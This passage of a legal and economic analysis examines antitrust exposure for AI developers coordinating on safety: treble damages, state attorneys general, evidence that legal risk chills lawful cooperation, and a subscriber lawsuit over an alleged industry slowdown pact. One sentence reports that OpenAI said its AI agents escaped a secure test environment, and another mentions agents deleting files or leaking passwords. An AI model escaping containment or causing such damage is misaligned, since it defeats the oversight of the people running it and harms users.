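ICLE compared the United States unfavourably with the European Union, where research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent have a safe harbour. The comparison understates the difference, because the European safe harbour is a binding regulation that also protects firms against private claims, while ICLE describes the American safety zones as statements of enforcement policy. Restoring those zones would therefore not give firms the same protection.

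On the other side, the American Antitrust Institute told the agencies that useful cooperation is already safe. Outside the inquiry, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, took a lawyer's middle position, arguing that existing routes leave developers more room than the debate suggests but protect them to varying degrees.

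In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted its panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes them anonymously. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters and opinions. Another warned the agencies not to weigh safety against lost competition, since the Supreme Court had arguably ruled this out in the engineers' case. Guidance within this limit could reassure developers about sharing test results, but it could hardly approve a pause on the ground that it makes people safer.

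### What the states can do

Even perfect federal guidance would leave the state attorneys general, who have powers under both federal and state law.

Since 1976 a federal statute has let a state attorney general sue for treble damages on behalf of the people who live in the state. This suit, called a *parens patriae* suit, covers individuals but not businesses, and the court must leave out any amount that duplicates an award for the same injury. The state does not need a judge to certify a class. If the defendants fixed prices, the state can prove the total harm with statistics instead of each person's loss.

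The rule that only direct purchasers can recover under federal law applies here too, and it makes these suits useless for most consumer goods, because people buy those from shops. But AI developers sell subscriptions directly to the public, so their subscribers are direct purchasers. An arbitration clause that keeps a subscriber out of court probably does not bind the state, which never signed it.

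The Justice Department and 33 states and territories sued Apple and major publishers for conspiring to raise the prices of electronic books, and a judge found Apple liable in 2013. The Justice Department obtained a court order, while the states and a private class obtained money for consumers, including $400 million from Apple.

States can also sue under their own antitrust statutes. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, lets indirect purchasers recover treble damages. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989), in which four states that had bought cement indirectly used their own laws to claim part of the settlements in a price-fixing case. The lower courts had rejected the claims because federal law bars indirect purchasers from damages. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that the bar is only an interpretation of the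 federal statute and that Congress meant federal antitrust law to add to state remedies, not replace them. States may therefore impose liability beyond what federal law allows, even if a defendant pays twice for the same overcharge.

Defendants could once hope to face all the suits in federal court before one judge, because a panel of judges can gather similar cases from around the country for discovery and other pretrial work. In 2021 the panel moved a suit that Texas and other states had brought against Google over advertising technology to New York, where private cases were pending. The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act of December 2022 exempted states' antitrust suits from this procedure (federal enforcers' suits were already exempt), and the panel sent the case back to Texas the next year. A developer could now have to fight several states in different courts on different schedules,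 and an early dismissal in one court would not end the suits in the others.

### One agreement, several claims

Suppose three developers adopt a joint standard that raises their prices, and a court rules it illegal. The overcharge totals $160 million. Companies that build apps on the models pay $100 million of it, and individual subscribers pay the other $60 million. The companies pass $70 million of their share on to their own customers. People in states that let indirect purchasers recover treble damages pay half of that $70 million.

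| Who claims | Under which law | Loss claimed | Claim after trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that buy access to the models | Federal | $100 million | $300 million |
| Subscribers, through a class action or their attorneys general | Federal | $60 million | $180 million |
| Customers of those companies | State | $35 million | $105 million |
| Total | | $195 million | $585 million |

The total is more than three times the overcharge because both the companies and the customers who actually bore the $35 million can claim it. State law raises the developers' exposure from $480 million to $585 million. The Justice Department or the FTC could also sue to end the standard. A favourable business review letter might make any of these suits less likely, but it would not bar any of them.

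A federal settlement also does not stop states from pursuing their own claims. In the case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026. A federal court meanwhile allowed a bipartisan group of attorneys general to proceed with claims against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

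### Have states acted against coordination among AI developers?

No state attorney general appears to have sued or publicly threatened AI developers for coordinating on safety. The known suit over an alleged slowdown agreement, described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is a private one.

The attorneys general have so far faulted developers for being too careless. In August 2026, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents about a security incident involving its models (WBAP's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Joins Coalition Pressing OpenAI Over Security Incident* (2026)). In October, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026)). The claims, brought under consumer protection law, allege deceptive safety marketing and a failure to protect young users (Kite's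 *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026)).

A state attorney general who accuses a company of neglecting safety would look inconsistent suing it for cooperating on safety tests. That gives developers some comfort about modest agreements but less about a pause, which an attorney general could present as a cartel that keeps better products from the state's businesses. Some attorneys general have already used antitrust law against climate alliances, and any of the fifty could bring the first case against an AI safety agreement without federal permission.

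## Is there evidence that firms gave up lawful cooperation for fear of suits?

Firms have abandoned joint projects because of antitrust risk. One advertising group closed two days after it was sued, and a judge later dismissed the suit. There is much less evidence that treble damages drove these decisions. Legal bills, official investigations and politics usually played a part too, and no court ever decided whether most of the abandoned projects were lawful.

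### Why the record is thin

Agreements that firms never made leave no public record, and some plans never reach a lawyer. The In House Lawyers Competition Law Association, a British group, told officials that people in a business may assume a joint project is risky and rule it out before the company's own lawyers have looked at it.

Few researchers have studied the question. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the literature on deterrence in *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* (2017). It found many studies of cartels and mergers but almost none of other agreements between firms, the category that would include most safety agreements. A CMA summary of the review describes deterrence as "an unobservable variable".

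Firms that explain why they gave up cooperation have reason to blame the law, because citing legal advice sounds better than admitting that the project cost too much. Law firms that commission surveys about legal risk also sell advice about it.

A firm's withdrawal from cooperation is convincing evidence only if the cooperation was lawful and the firm feared a lawsuit, not just bad publicity or political hostility. Hardly any known example clearly meets both conditions.

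### Class actions and the price of bread

Private damages change how firms behave. The best measurement concerns white bread, which the Justice Department investigated for price fixing more often than any other product between 1965 and 1976. In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1978; results published in a journal in 1981), Block, Nold and Sidak estimated the cost of making a one-pound loaf in 20 large cities over those years. They then calculated the markup of price over cost, which collusion would raise.

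The study also found that after the Justice Department filed a price-fixing case against bakers in one city, markups there fell by about 4.5 percentage points. The deterrent effect was the fall of about 2 points in neighbouring cities, where nobody had charged the bakers.

The neighbours may have feared class actions more than criminal penalties. Criminal fines averaged $20,690 per firm in 1976 dollars, or 0.31 per cent of annual sales, and no defendant in the cases studied went to prison. Class action settlements averaged 2.87 per cent of the defendants' annual sales, and in one Arizona case they came to almost 20 per cent.

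Block and colleagues therefore split their data at the first class action against bakers. Before that suit, a government case had no measurable effect on markups in neighbouring cities, but afterwards a case lowered them by about 3 points. The data did not support rising fines or the price controls of the early 1970s as explanations for the change.

This is good evidence that firms respond to private liability, though it covers one product and only 208 observations, and the model explains less than a tenth of the variation in markups. The study cannot separate the effect of trebling from that of class actions, since both were in force whenever the effect appeared. Almost every class action in the data also followed a government case, so the study does not show what effect private suits would have without one.

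More importantly, the study measures the deterrence of collusion. Bakers who cut their markups were giving up secret price fixing, as the law intends. Firms that respond to the threat of suits in this way should also be wary of lawful agreements that a court might condemn by mistake. Block and Sidak made a version of this argument in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, reasoning that because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake efficient conduct for collusion, the law should not threaten price fixers with enormous penalties that are rarely imposed. This argument is theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on joint ventures as Block, Nold and Sidak measured the effect on bread prices.

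### What lawyers and companies report

Surveys come closer to measuring lawful cooperation, but they rely on what people say. The Office of Fair Trading, which the CMA later replaced, commissioned two in Britain, one run by Deloitte in 2007 and the other by London Economics in 2011. Both estimated how many agreements firms had abandoned or significantly changed because of competition law, and divided that number by the number of cases the authorities had brought in the same period.

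| Who answered | Cartels deterred per case | Commercial agreements deterred per case |
|---|---|---|
| 234 senior competition lawyers (2007) | 4.6 (3.5 to 5.7) | 7.4 (3.9 to 10.9) |
| 202 companies (2007) | 16 (9 to 24) | 29 (17 to 41) |
| Larger firms among 809 businesses (2011) | 28 (16 to 41) | 40 (21 to 58) |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals, shown in brackets, are wide. Deloitte thought the companies' figures were higher than the lawyers' because firms drop many plans without asking an outside lawyer. That fits what the British in-house lawyers described.

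Commercial agreements are the closer match to the cooperation at issue here, and 29 or 40 abandoned or altered agreements per case is a lot. But nobody knows how many of them were harmless. The economist Cento Veljanovski criticised the studies for counting a beneficial agreement that a firm gave up as a success for enforcement. The ratios therefore include some chilling effect as well as the deterrence that the authorities wanted.

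*The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (London Economics, 2011) also found that businesses ranked damage to their reputation and criminal sanctions first as reasons to comply, with financial penalties close behind. Competition lawyers ranked financial penalties first. If this holds in the United States, the size of a possible judgment may matter more to a developer's lawyers than to its executives.

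A Dutch survey comes closest to measuring the chilling effect. In 2011, Van der Noll and colleagues questioned 97 advisers, most of them lawyers, and 512 companies, according to the CMA review. The advisers described 879 cases in which a company had asked about conduct it was unsure of. The company changed its plan in 39 per cent of them, dropped it in 32 per cent and went ahead in 29 per cent. In 106 cases, or 12 per cent, the advisers thought that cartel law had deterred an agreement that would have been good for competition.

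If all 106 were among the plans that companies changed or dropped, about one in six of those plans was worth having. That is a substantial share. The respondents knew the details, but they were judging their own clients' plans, which probably made them generous. The survey does not separate plans that companies improved slightly from plans they dropped, and the law that deterred these companies did not include treble damages.

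### Sustainability projects

The law firm Linklaters commissioned a 2020 poll of 200 sustainability leaders about environmental projects between competitors. Nearly six in ten businesses had walked away from a joint initiative because the legal risk was too high, according to Scottish Legal News' *Businesses call for changes to competition rules to boost collaboration*. In the same poll, 93 per cent wanted to work closely with their peers.

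For the larger 2023 poll, the polling company Censuswide questioned 502 managers, executives and owners working on sustainability in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands between 30 June and 14 July, according to Linklaters' *Competition Law remains a barrier to sustainability collaborations*. Of these, 82 per cent thought it important to work with peers, and 60 per cent were put off by fear of breaking competition rules and of litigation. Linklaters' *Competition law and sustainability collaborations* gives the latter figure as 57 per cent, a difference too small to matter in a sample of this size.

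The wording matters more, because the same result was reported in two ways. Sustainable Brands, a trade publication, reported that 60 per cent said competition law had played a role in their not pursuing a project, up from 48 per cent in 2020. edie's *Corporates cite litigation fears as reasons for poor uptake of ESG collaboration* calls the law a "deciding factor" for the same 60 per cent, which is a much stronger claim. edie also reported that, in a separate answer, more than half knew of projects their companies had not pursued because the legal risk seemed too high, about the same as in 2020. Whether the chill grew between 2020 and 2023 therefore depends on the question.

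The respondents were also poorly placed to judge. They worked on sustainability, wanted the projects to succeed and may never have read the legal advice. About a third were not confident that they knew what the law permits. A respondent could answer yes after one abandoned project in a whole career, so 60 per cent could do so even if only a small percentage of projects were abandoned. About a third had taken part in each of the most common kinds of collaboration, such as pooling logistics or developing greener packaging. The polls are decent evidence that competition law discourages some cooperation, but weak evidence of how much it discourages or whether that cooperation was lawful.

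### An advertising alliance closes in two days

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which wrote shared standards that helped companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. On 6 August 2024, Elon Musk's X Corp sued the federation, the alliance and several large advertisers in a federal court in Texas. X claimed that they had used the standards to organise a boycott that cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Two days later the alliance halted its activities, saying it could not afford to fight the suit (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

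X lost its suit on 26 March 2026, when Judge Jane Boyle ruled that it had not shown any harm of the kind federal antitrust law covers (Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026)). It made no difference that X might have lost revenue or had to cut its prices (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026)). "X has not stated an antitrust injury," she wrote (MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). The antitrust injury requirement is the *Brunswick* rule that protects joint ventures from complaining rivals. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so X cannot file the same claims again (The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*).

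No other known case comes as close to proving a chilling effect. The alliance closed at once and gave the cost of the lawsuit as its reason, and the plaintiff, X, turned out to have no claim. However, Judge Boyle decided only that X could not sue, not that the advertisers' cooperation was lawful. The alliance was also under political attack, because a committee of the House of Representatives had accused it the month before of running illegal boycotts. And the federation that created the alliance stayed in the case and won.

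The alliance feared the cost of defending a suit (*c* in the decision model), not a trebled judgment. An organisation whose whole budget is smaller than *c* will close however good its case is, and neither single damages nor claim reduction would help it. Single damages would probably not have stopped X from suing either, since it believed it had lost billions. An AI industry body with a small budget would face the same risk unless its members agreed beforehand to pay for its defence.

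Rumble, a video platform, also sued the federation over the same alliance that month. Judge Boyle dismissed that case too, without reaching the merits, partly because it had nothing to do with Texas, as JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reported. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Rumble could sue again elsewhere.

### The climate alliances

Between 2021 and 2024, hundreds of insurers, banks and investors belonged to alliances whose members promised to cut the emissions they finance or insure to net zero. Republican officials accused these groups of being cartels that deprived fossil fuel companies of money.

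| Alliance | Official pressure | What its members did |
|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | 23 state attorneys general wrote to members in May 2023 | Munich Re left in March 2023 and many of the largest members in the following months; it closed in April 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 19 attorneys general began investigating six large American banks in October 2022 | All six left between early December 2024 and early January 2025; it closed in October 2025 |
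| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | Texas and ten other states sued three managers in November 2024 | Vanguard left in December 2022 and BlackRock in January 2025; it suspended its work days later |
| Climate Action 100+ | House Republicans demanded information from more than 130 companies in July 2024 | More than 70 investors had left by December 2024 |

The insurers are the best example of firms giving up cooperation for fear of antitrust law. When Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, it said insurers could hardly pursue climate goals together without serious antitrust risk. Several more of the biggest members left within two weeks of the attorneys general's letter. But the members had promised to cut the emissions of the customers they insured, and a court might well have treated that as an agreement among competitors to turn some customers away. Nobody sued, so no court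 decided whether the promise was lawful.

The timing of the banks' departure suggests politics more than fear of suits. They stayed for two years after the investigation began, then all left within about a month, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The states sued the asset managers in the same weeks, which may have contributed. The banks mostly said they would pursue their climate goals on their own, which is consistent with either explanation.

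Asset managers also had commercial reasons to leave the alliance. Texas's school endowment withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock in March 2024 because of the company's climate policies. BlackRock said its membership had caused confusion and brought legal inquiries from public officials. Vanguard left almost two years before the Texas suit, saying it wanted to make its independence clear to investors.

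Burkholder argues in *Weaponized Uncertainty*, an undergraduate law review article, that investigations alone broke up climate coalitions, without any ruling against them. Climate Action 100+ fits this claim only partly. The House committee that investigated the group counted 70 departures, but it wanted credit for them. Two very large investors, State Street and JPMorgan's fund arm, left in February 2024, five months before the committee wrote to 130 companies, and State Street objected to the group's new requirements. However, the committee was already investigating the group when they left, so they may still have had a legal motive.

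Burkholder also points to the four carmakers that agreed with California on stricter emission limits in 2019. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it closed in February 2020 without charges, while other carmakers sided with the federal government against California. The four stayed in the agreement, and in August 2020 they and Volvo made the commitments binding. They wanted a single predictable standard, and that private benefit probably outweighed the legal risk.

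*Texas v. BlackRock* shows why some of this fear may have been justified. The states allege that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own large stakes in competing coal companies, pressed those companies to produce less coal, and that this raised electricity prices. They cite the managers' membership in climate alliances as evidence that the managers had agreed to do so. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a brief supporting the states, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the claims go ahead.

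That early ruling shows that a lawyer who advised leaving the alliances was responding to a real risk, though it does not establish that the alliances were illegal.

The alliances are therefore good evidence that official antitrust pressure, together with political and commercial pressure, can drive members out of a coalition without a court judgment. They are weak evidence about the effect of private damages suits. State attorneys general can seek treble damages, but they and their allies could also hold hearings and move public money, which private plaintiffs cannot do.

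### Europe has a chill without treble damages

If trebling and the ban on contribution were the main reason firms give up lawful cooperation, firms should cooperate more freely where the law has neither, as in the European Union. The EU's 2014 directive on antitrust damages gives victims full compensation with interest and forbids multiple damages. Participants in a violation are jointly liable, as in the United States, but they have a right of contribution, and claim reduction applies when one of them settles. In some circumstances, a small company whose survival is at stake owes money only to its own direct and indirect customers.

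In the earlier example of four firms, D faced $2.7 billion after the other three had settled. Under the European rules it would face about $100 million plus interest.

European firms nevertheless report a chill. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *Modernising competition law* (2020) that many people thought legal uncertainty was discouraging desirable cooperation on sustainability. The Dutch advisers counted their 106 lost or altered agreements in 2011, and four of the five countries in the 2023 Linklaters poll were European. The European results were no milder than the American ones. According to Responsible Investor's *US antitrust chilling effect yet to spread to corporates, survey suggests*, the American companies were "no more likely to back out" of climate projects than the others.

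Firms can therefore be deterred from lawful cooperation even without treble damages. Cutting American damages to the European level would probably leave much of their reluctance in place, at least for environmental projects.

The comparison does not rule out an effect from trebling. If the five countries had equal numbers of respondents, only about 100 were American, and a result from 100 people can easily be off by ten percentage points. The two groups were also not fully separate, because a large European company that works with American rivals can be sued in the United States. Munich Re, for example, is German, but the attorneys general who wrote to its fellow members were American. Europe has no trebling, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and European lawyers may fear that fine as much as American lawyers fear class actions.

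Guidance seems to encourage cooperation even without any change in damages. The European Commission published rules on sustainability agreements in 2023, and authorities in Britain and the Netherlands issued their own. In a Linklaters poll that summer, over half of respondents were prepared to go ahead with projects they had previously thought too risky. Burkholder lists agreements that European authorities have since accepted, including a shared system for reusing plastic in Germany and common environmental reporting by Dutch banks. But more than a third of the poll respondents had not heard of the European and British guidance, and stated willingness is weaker evidence than a signed agreement.

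### Is the chill "unsubstantiated"?

The American Antitrust Institute used this word for the suggestion it wanted the federal agencies to drop. It has a point about the agencies, whose 2000 guidelines mentioned only "a perception" of a chill and cited nothing. But the Institute's evidence is that collaborations are common and challenges are few, and that would look much the same if the law deterred a good deal of lawful cooperation.

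Widespread collaboration and few legal challenges do not rule out deterrence. Suppose firms consider 1,000 harmless joint projects and drop 12 per cent of them, the share in the Dutch survey. An observer would still see 880 projects go ahead, and few would be challenged because the surviving projects are the safest ones. The CMA review warns of the same ambiguity in its own field, where an authority may have few cases because it misses violations or because it has deterred them.

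X's suit is also a counterexample to the Institute's argument that companies without an antitrust injury have little reason to sue and cannot impose costs beyond the complaint stage. The judge found that X had no antitrust injury, but X had sued anyway. The complaint stage lasted more than 19 months, and by its end the alliance had been gone for almost that long. A wealthy plaintiff with a grievance may sue even when it is unlikely to win.

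This is only one alliance, and most joint ventures never face a plaintiff like X. The Institute's reasoning probably holds for ordinary commercial projects, such as two firms sharing a factory. It is weaker for cooperation that has wealthy or political opponents, as work on brand safety and climate goals did. AI safety may be in this group, since subscribers have already sued developers over an alleged slowdown.

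Courts may already have offset part of the deterrent effect by narrowing antitrust law. *AAI's Transition Report on Competition Policy* (2008), from the American Antitrust Institute, quotes a speech by William Kovacic, then chair of the FTC. Kovacic linked a "dramatic retrenchment" in what counts as an antitrust violation to the view that treble damages, class actions and wide discovery deter legitimate conduct.

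ICLE makes the opposite claim, that firms lose useful collaborations before they begin. The Dutch survey and the end of the advertising alliance give some support to the idea that antitrust risk in general deters cooperation. But neither ICLE nor anyone else has produced a clear case of firms giving up lawful cooperation that they would have pursued if they had faced only single damages.

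## Who could sue over an AI safety agreement, and for how much?

Customers have already sued AI developers over an alleged safety agreement, though the developers had not signed one. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. They allege that the companies in effect made a pause agreement by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic* (No. 3:26-cv-10693), is in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

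### From an essay to a lawsuit in six days

On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the plaintiffs treat as the offer. According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), they quote Amodei as calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of progress, which would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei also saw the legal difficulty and suggested in the essay that the US government mediate the talks between companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

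The other three companies' leaders replied publicly the same day. Musk reposted the proposal within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers "need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would take the first step in Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

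On 14 September Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers sued on 18 September.

The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination started earlier. In July, senior employees of several leading developers had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and the plaintiffs say that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since then. The statement is weak evidence by itself, because it asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together. The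 working group would be stronger evidence if the plaintiffs can show that its members discussed how fast to develop AI.

The complaint contains one claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs ask for treble damages, a court order ending the alleged agreement, and a jury trial. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's Gemini. The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

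The plaintiffs object only to competitors settling questions of AI safety among themselves. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They do not say that the companies invented the danger. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, as saying that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety.

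### Do public statements make an agreement?

The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes its central allegation, that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The Buist plaintiffs therefore have more than the telephone subscribers in *Twombly*, who could show only that the companies had behaved alike.

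However, the statements lack basic terms of an agreement, such as how much the companies would slow down, for how long, and who would check. Missing terms do not automatically defeat the claim, since competitors who agree in principle to raise prices break the law even before they settle on a figure. But the plaintiffs must show that each company committed itself to a common plan, and a company can agree with an essay without promising to act on it.

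The evidence is strongest against OpenAI, because Altman committed the company to a step and Lehane confirmed joint work. Lehane's confirmation also covers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but joint work on safety testing would probably be lawful, so the plaintiffs need to show that the three companies worked together on the pace of development. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, and the published accounts contain little evidence against it beyond Musk's post. If a jury still found that SpaceXAI had joined, it would be jointly liable for overcharges on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as on Grok.

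The plaintiffs also use the companies' worries about antitrust law against them. Stan reports that in a passage on "consciousness of antitrust risk", the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They add that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

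A jury might find this persuasive, even though people ask for a waiver when they are unsure of the law as well as when they know they are breaking it. If Amodei thought the companies needed permission before they could talk, that also suggests they had not yet agreed. Altman's remark is ambiguous too. He said OpenAI would begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, and that work could mean safety checks that OpenAI carries out alone. Under the per se rule, a civil plaintiff does not have to prove a bad motive, so the waiver request matters mainly as evidence that an agreement existed.

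### The same price for a slower product

The Buist plaintiffs complain that the price stayed the same while the product fell behind what competition would have delivered, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of a price increase. They argue that developers market paid plans as offering access to their best models and steady improvements, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for less. They call the difference a *quality-adjusted overcharge*.

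A simple model shows how such an overcharge would grow. Let *R* be what buyers spend in a year. Let *g* be the yearly rise, as a share of the price, in what the service would be worth to them under competition. If an agreement slows that rise by a fraction *σ*, then after *t* years the service is worth *σgt* less than it should be. Adding this up over an agreement that lasts *T* years gives a total overcharge of

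*R* × *σ* × *g* × *T*² ÷ 2.

Suppose competition would raise the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 12 per cent over a year, and an agreement cuts that improvement by a third. The shortfall starts at zero and reaches 4 per cent by the end of the year, so it averages 2 per cent. A subscriber who paid $240 has lost $4.80 and could recover $14.40 after trebling.

The damage grows with the square of *T*, so an agreement that lasts twice as long does four times the damage. The loss would continue after the agreement ended, because the models would still be behind.

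The complaint's biggest weakness, which the plaintiffs concede, is that the overcharge in the formula is about zero so far. The companies allegedly agreed in September 2026, and developers take months to produce a new model, so no slower product had reached customers when the plaintiffs sued. Section 4 of the Clayton Act gives damages only for an injury that has already happened, but Section 16 lets private plaintiffs seek court orders against threatened losses too. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' investments and release dates, and that a court should stop it before the harm reaches customers. A court order would cost the defendants little compared with treble damages, but it would end the cooperation.

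Even after slower models ship, the plaintiffs must prove how fast the companies would have gone without an agreement. Economists in a price-fixing case can compare the cartel's prices with prices before and after it, or with prices in a market it did not reach. Here they might compare the four companies with developers outside the agreement, or with the companies' own earlier record. But the outsiders may be copying the leaders, and AI progress was too uneven before September 2026 to provide a reliable trend.

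The plaintiffs must also leave out any slowdown that a company chose for itself, which they accept is lawful. About a week after they sued, OpenAI said its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported. OpenAI would surely say it made this decision alone, but the plaintiffs could reply that stopping was easier because OpenAI expected its rivals to slow down too. An economist would find it very hard to divide the delay between these two causes.

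The defendants have two more replies on the size of the loss. A better model might have come with a more expensive subscription, in which case customers would have paid for the improvement. Safety is also part of quality, so a fair measure of quality would count the benefit to subscribers if the delay made their AI agents less likely to delete files or leak passwords.

### Where the case stands

Levine reported on 3 October that the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had yet responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other three companies' on 15 October. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was set for 23 December. No judge has certified a class, and none appears to have ruled on the complaint by early December.

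Defendants in such cases normally begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. Even if the companies won at this stage, they would wait until the middle of 2028 at the average pace Davis and Clark found for such dismissals, and the suit would still be pending during any pause they made before then.

### An earlier suit by ChatGPT subscribers

Eleven subscribers had already filed an overcharge claim in the same federal district in October 2025, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). They claimed that a secret agreement with Microsoft required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing service, which inflated the price of ChatGPT. Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026) reports that Microsoft called their alleged injury indirect and speculative.

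In September 2026 the judge dismissed the subscribers' antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal is a bad sign for the Buist plaintiffs, but their position is better in one way, because they bought directly from the companies they are suing, while the Microsoft plaintiffs blamed one company for a price that another charged. The objection that the Buist plaintiffs' loss is speculative still applies, perhaps with more force, since the Microsoft plaintiffs complained of prices they had already paid.

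### Can arbitration clauses keep subscribers out of court?

Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. If courts enforce such a clause, those customers cannot bring a class action, and hardly any of them will arbitrate over $14.40. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a ban on class proceedings even though proving the antitrust claim would have cost each merchant more than it could win. Arbitrators can still award treble damages, but small claims pose little threat to a defendant when customers cannot combine them.

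Microsoft tried to rely on the arbitration clause in OpenAI's user terms, according to Riley's *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (2025). Those terms are a contract between the subscribers and OpenAI, not Microsoft. OpenAI can invoke its own terms in *Buist*, so Microsoft's defeat is a poor guide to whether OpenAI will succeed.

Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for all the harm, so a ChatGPT subscriber could leave OpenAI out of the suit and claim the overcharge on ChatGPT from Anthropic or Google. Those companies would then be in Microsoft's position, trying to use a clause in a contract they never signed. Courts sometimes allow this when the claim is closely tied to the contract, so the subscriber's tactic might fail. If it worked, OpenAI's clause would protect OpenAI, and its co-defendants would have to pay its customers' damages.

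SpaceXAI also has an arbitration clause, but a judge refused to enforce it in October 2026. Devin Rose, who opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and later bought a $30 monthly subscription, had sued over the subscription's automatic renewal. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise found the sign-up page did not give users reasonably clear notice of the terms. The link to the terms was at the very bottom of the screen, well below the sign-up buttons, so someone signing up by email had no reason to read that far. Users did not have to tick a box or otherwise acknowledge the terms. Another judge in the district had ruled the same way about the same page in August.

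Those rulings help Grok users who signed up through that page. SpaceXAI can fix the problem for new customers by adding a box to tick, so the gap in its protection may close over time. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a proposed class action over Anthropic's advertising of Claude's most expensive plans is going ahead in a California federal court, which suggests Claude subscribers can sue there. Arbitration clauses could therefore remove a large part of the proposed class in *Buist*, mainly ChatGPT users, but probably not all of it.

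### Who else could sue?

Subscribers are the plaintiffs with the smallest individual stakes. Others have more money at risk or more freedom to sue.

| Possible plaintiff | Loss it could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that buy access to models directly | Higher prices, or later and weaker models | They depend on the developers they would sue |
| Resellers, such as cloud companies | The whole overcharge, even if they passed it on | The largest are also the developers' investors and partners |
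| Rival developers | Sales lost because a standard shut them out | They must show harm to competition, not only to themselves |
| State attorneys general | Residents' losses and the state's own purchases | Suing over safety work may look bad politically |

*Businesses that buy directly* pose the most serious threat of a suit over a pause. A software company that has built its product on Claude or ChatGPT may spend tens of millions of dollars a year on the model, and can afford its own lawyers. But if it spent $50 million and the overcharge were 2 per cent, its trebled claim would be $3 million, less than the suit would cost. It would probably wait for a class action or sue jointly with other buyers, unless the delay had cost it far more than it cost the average buyer.

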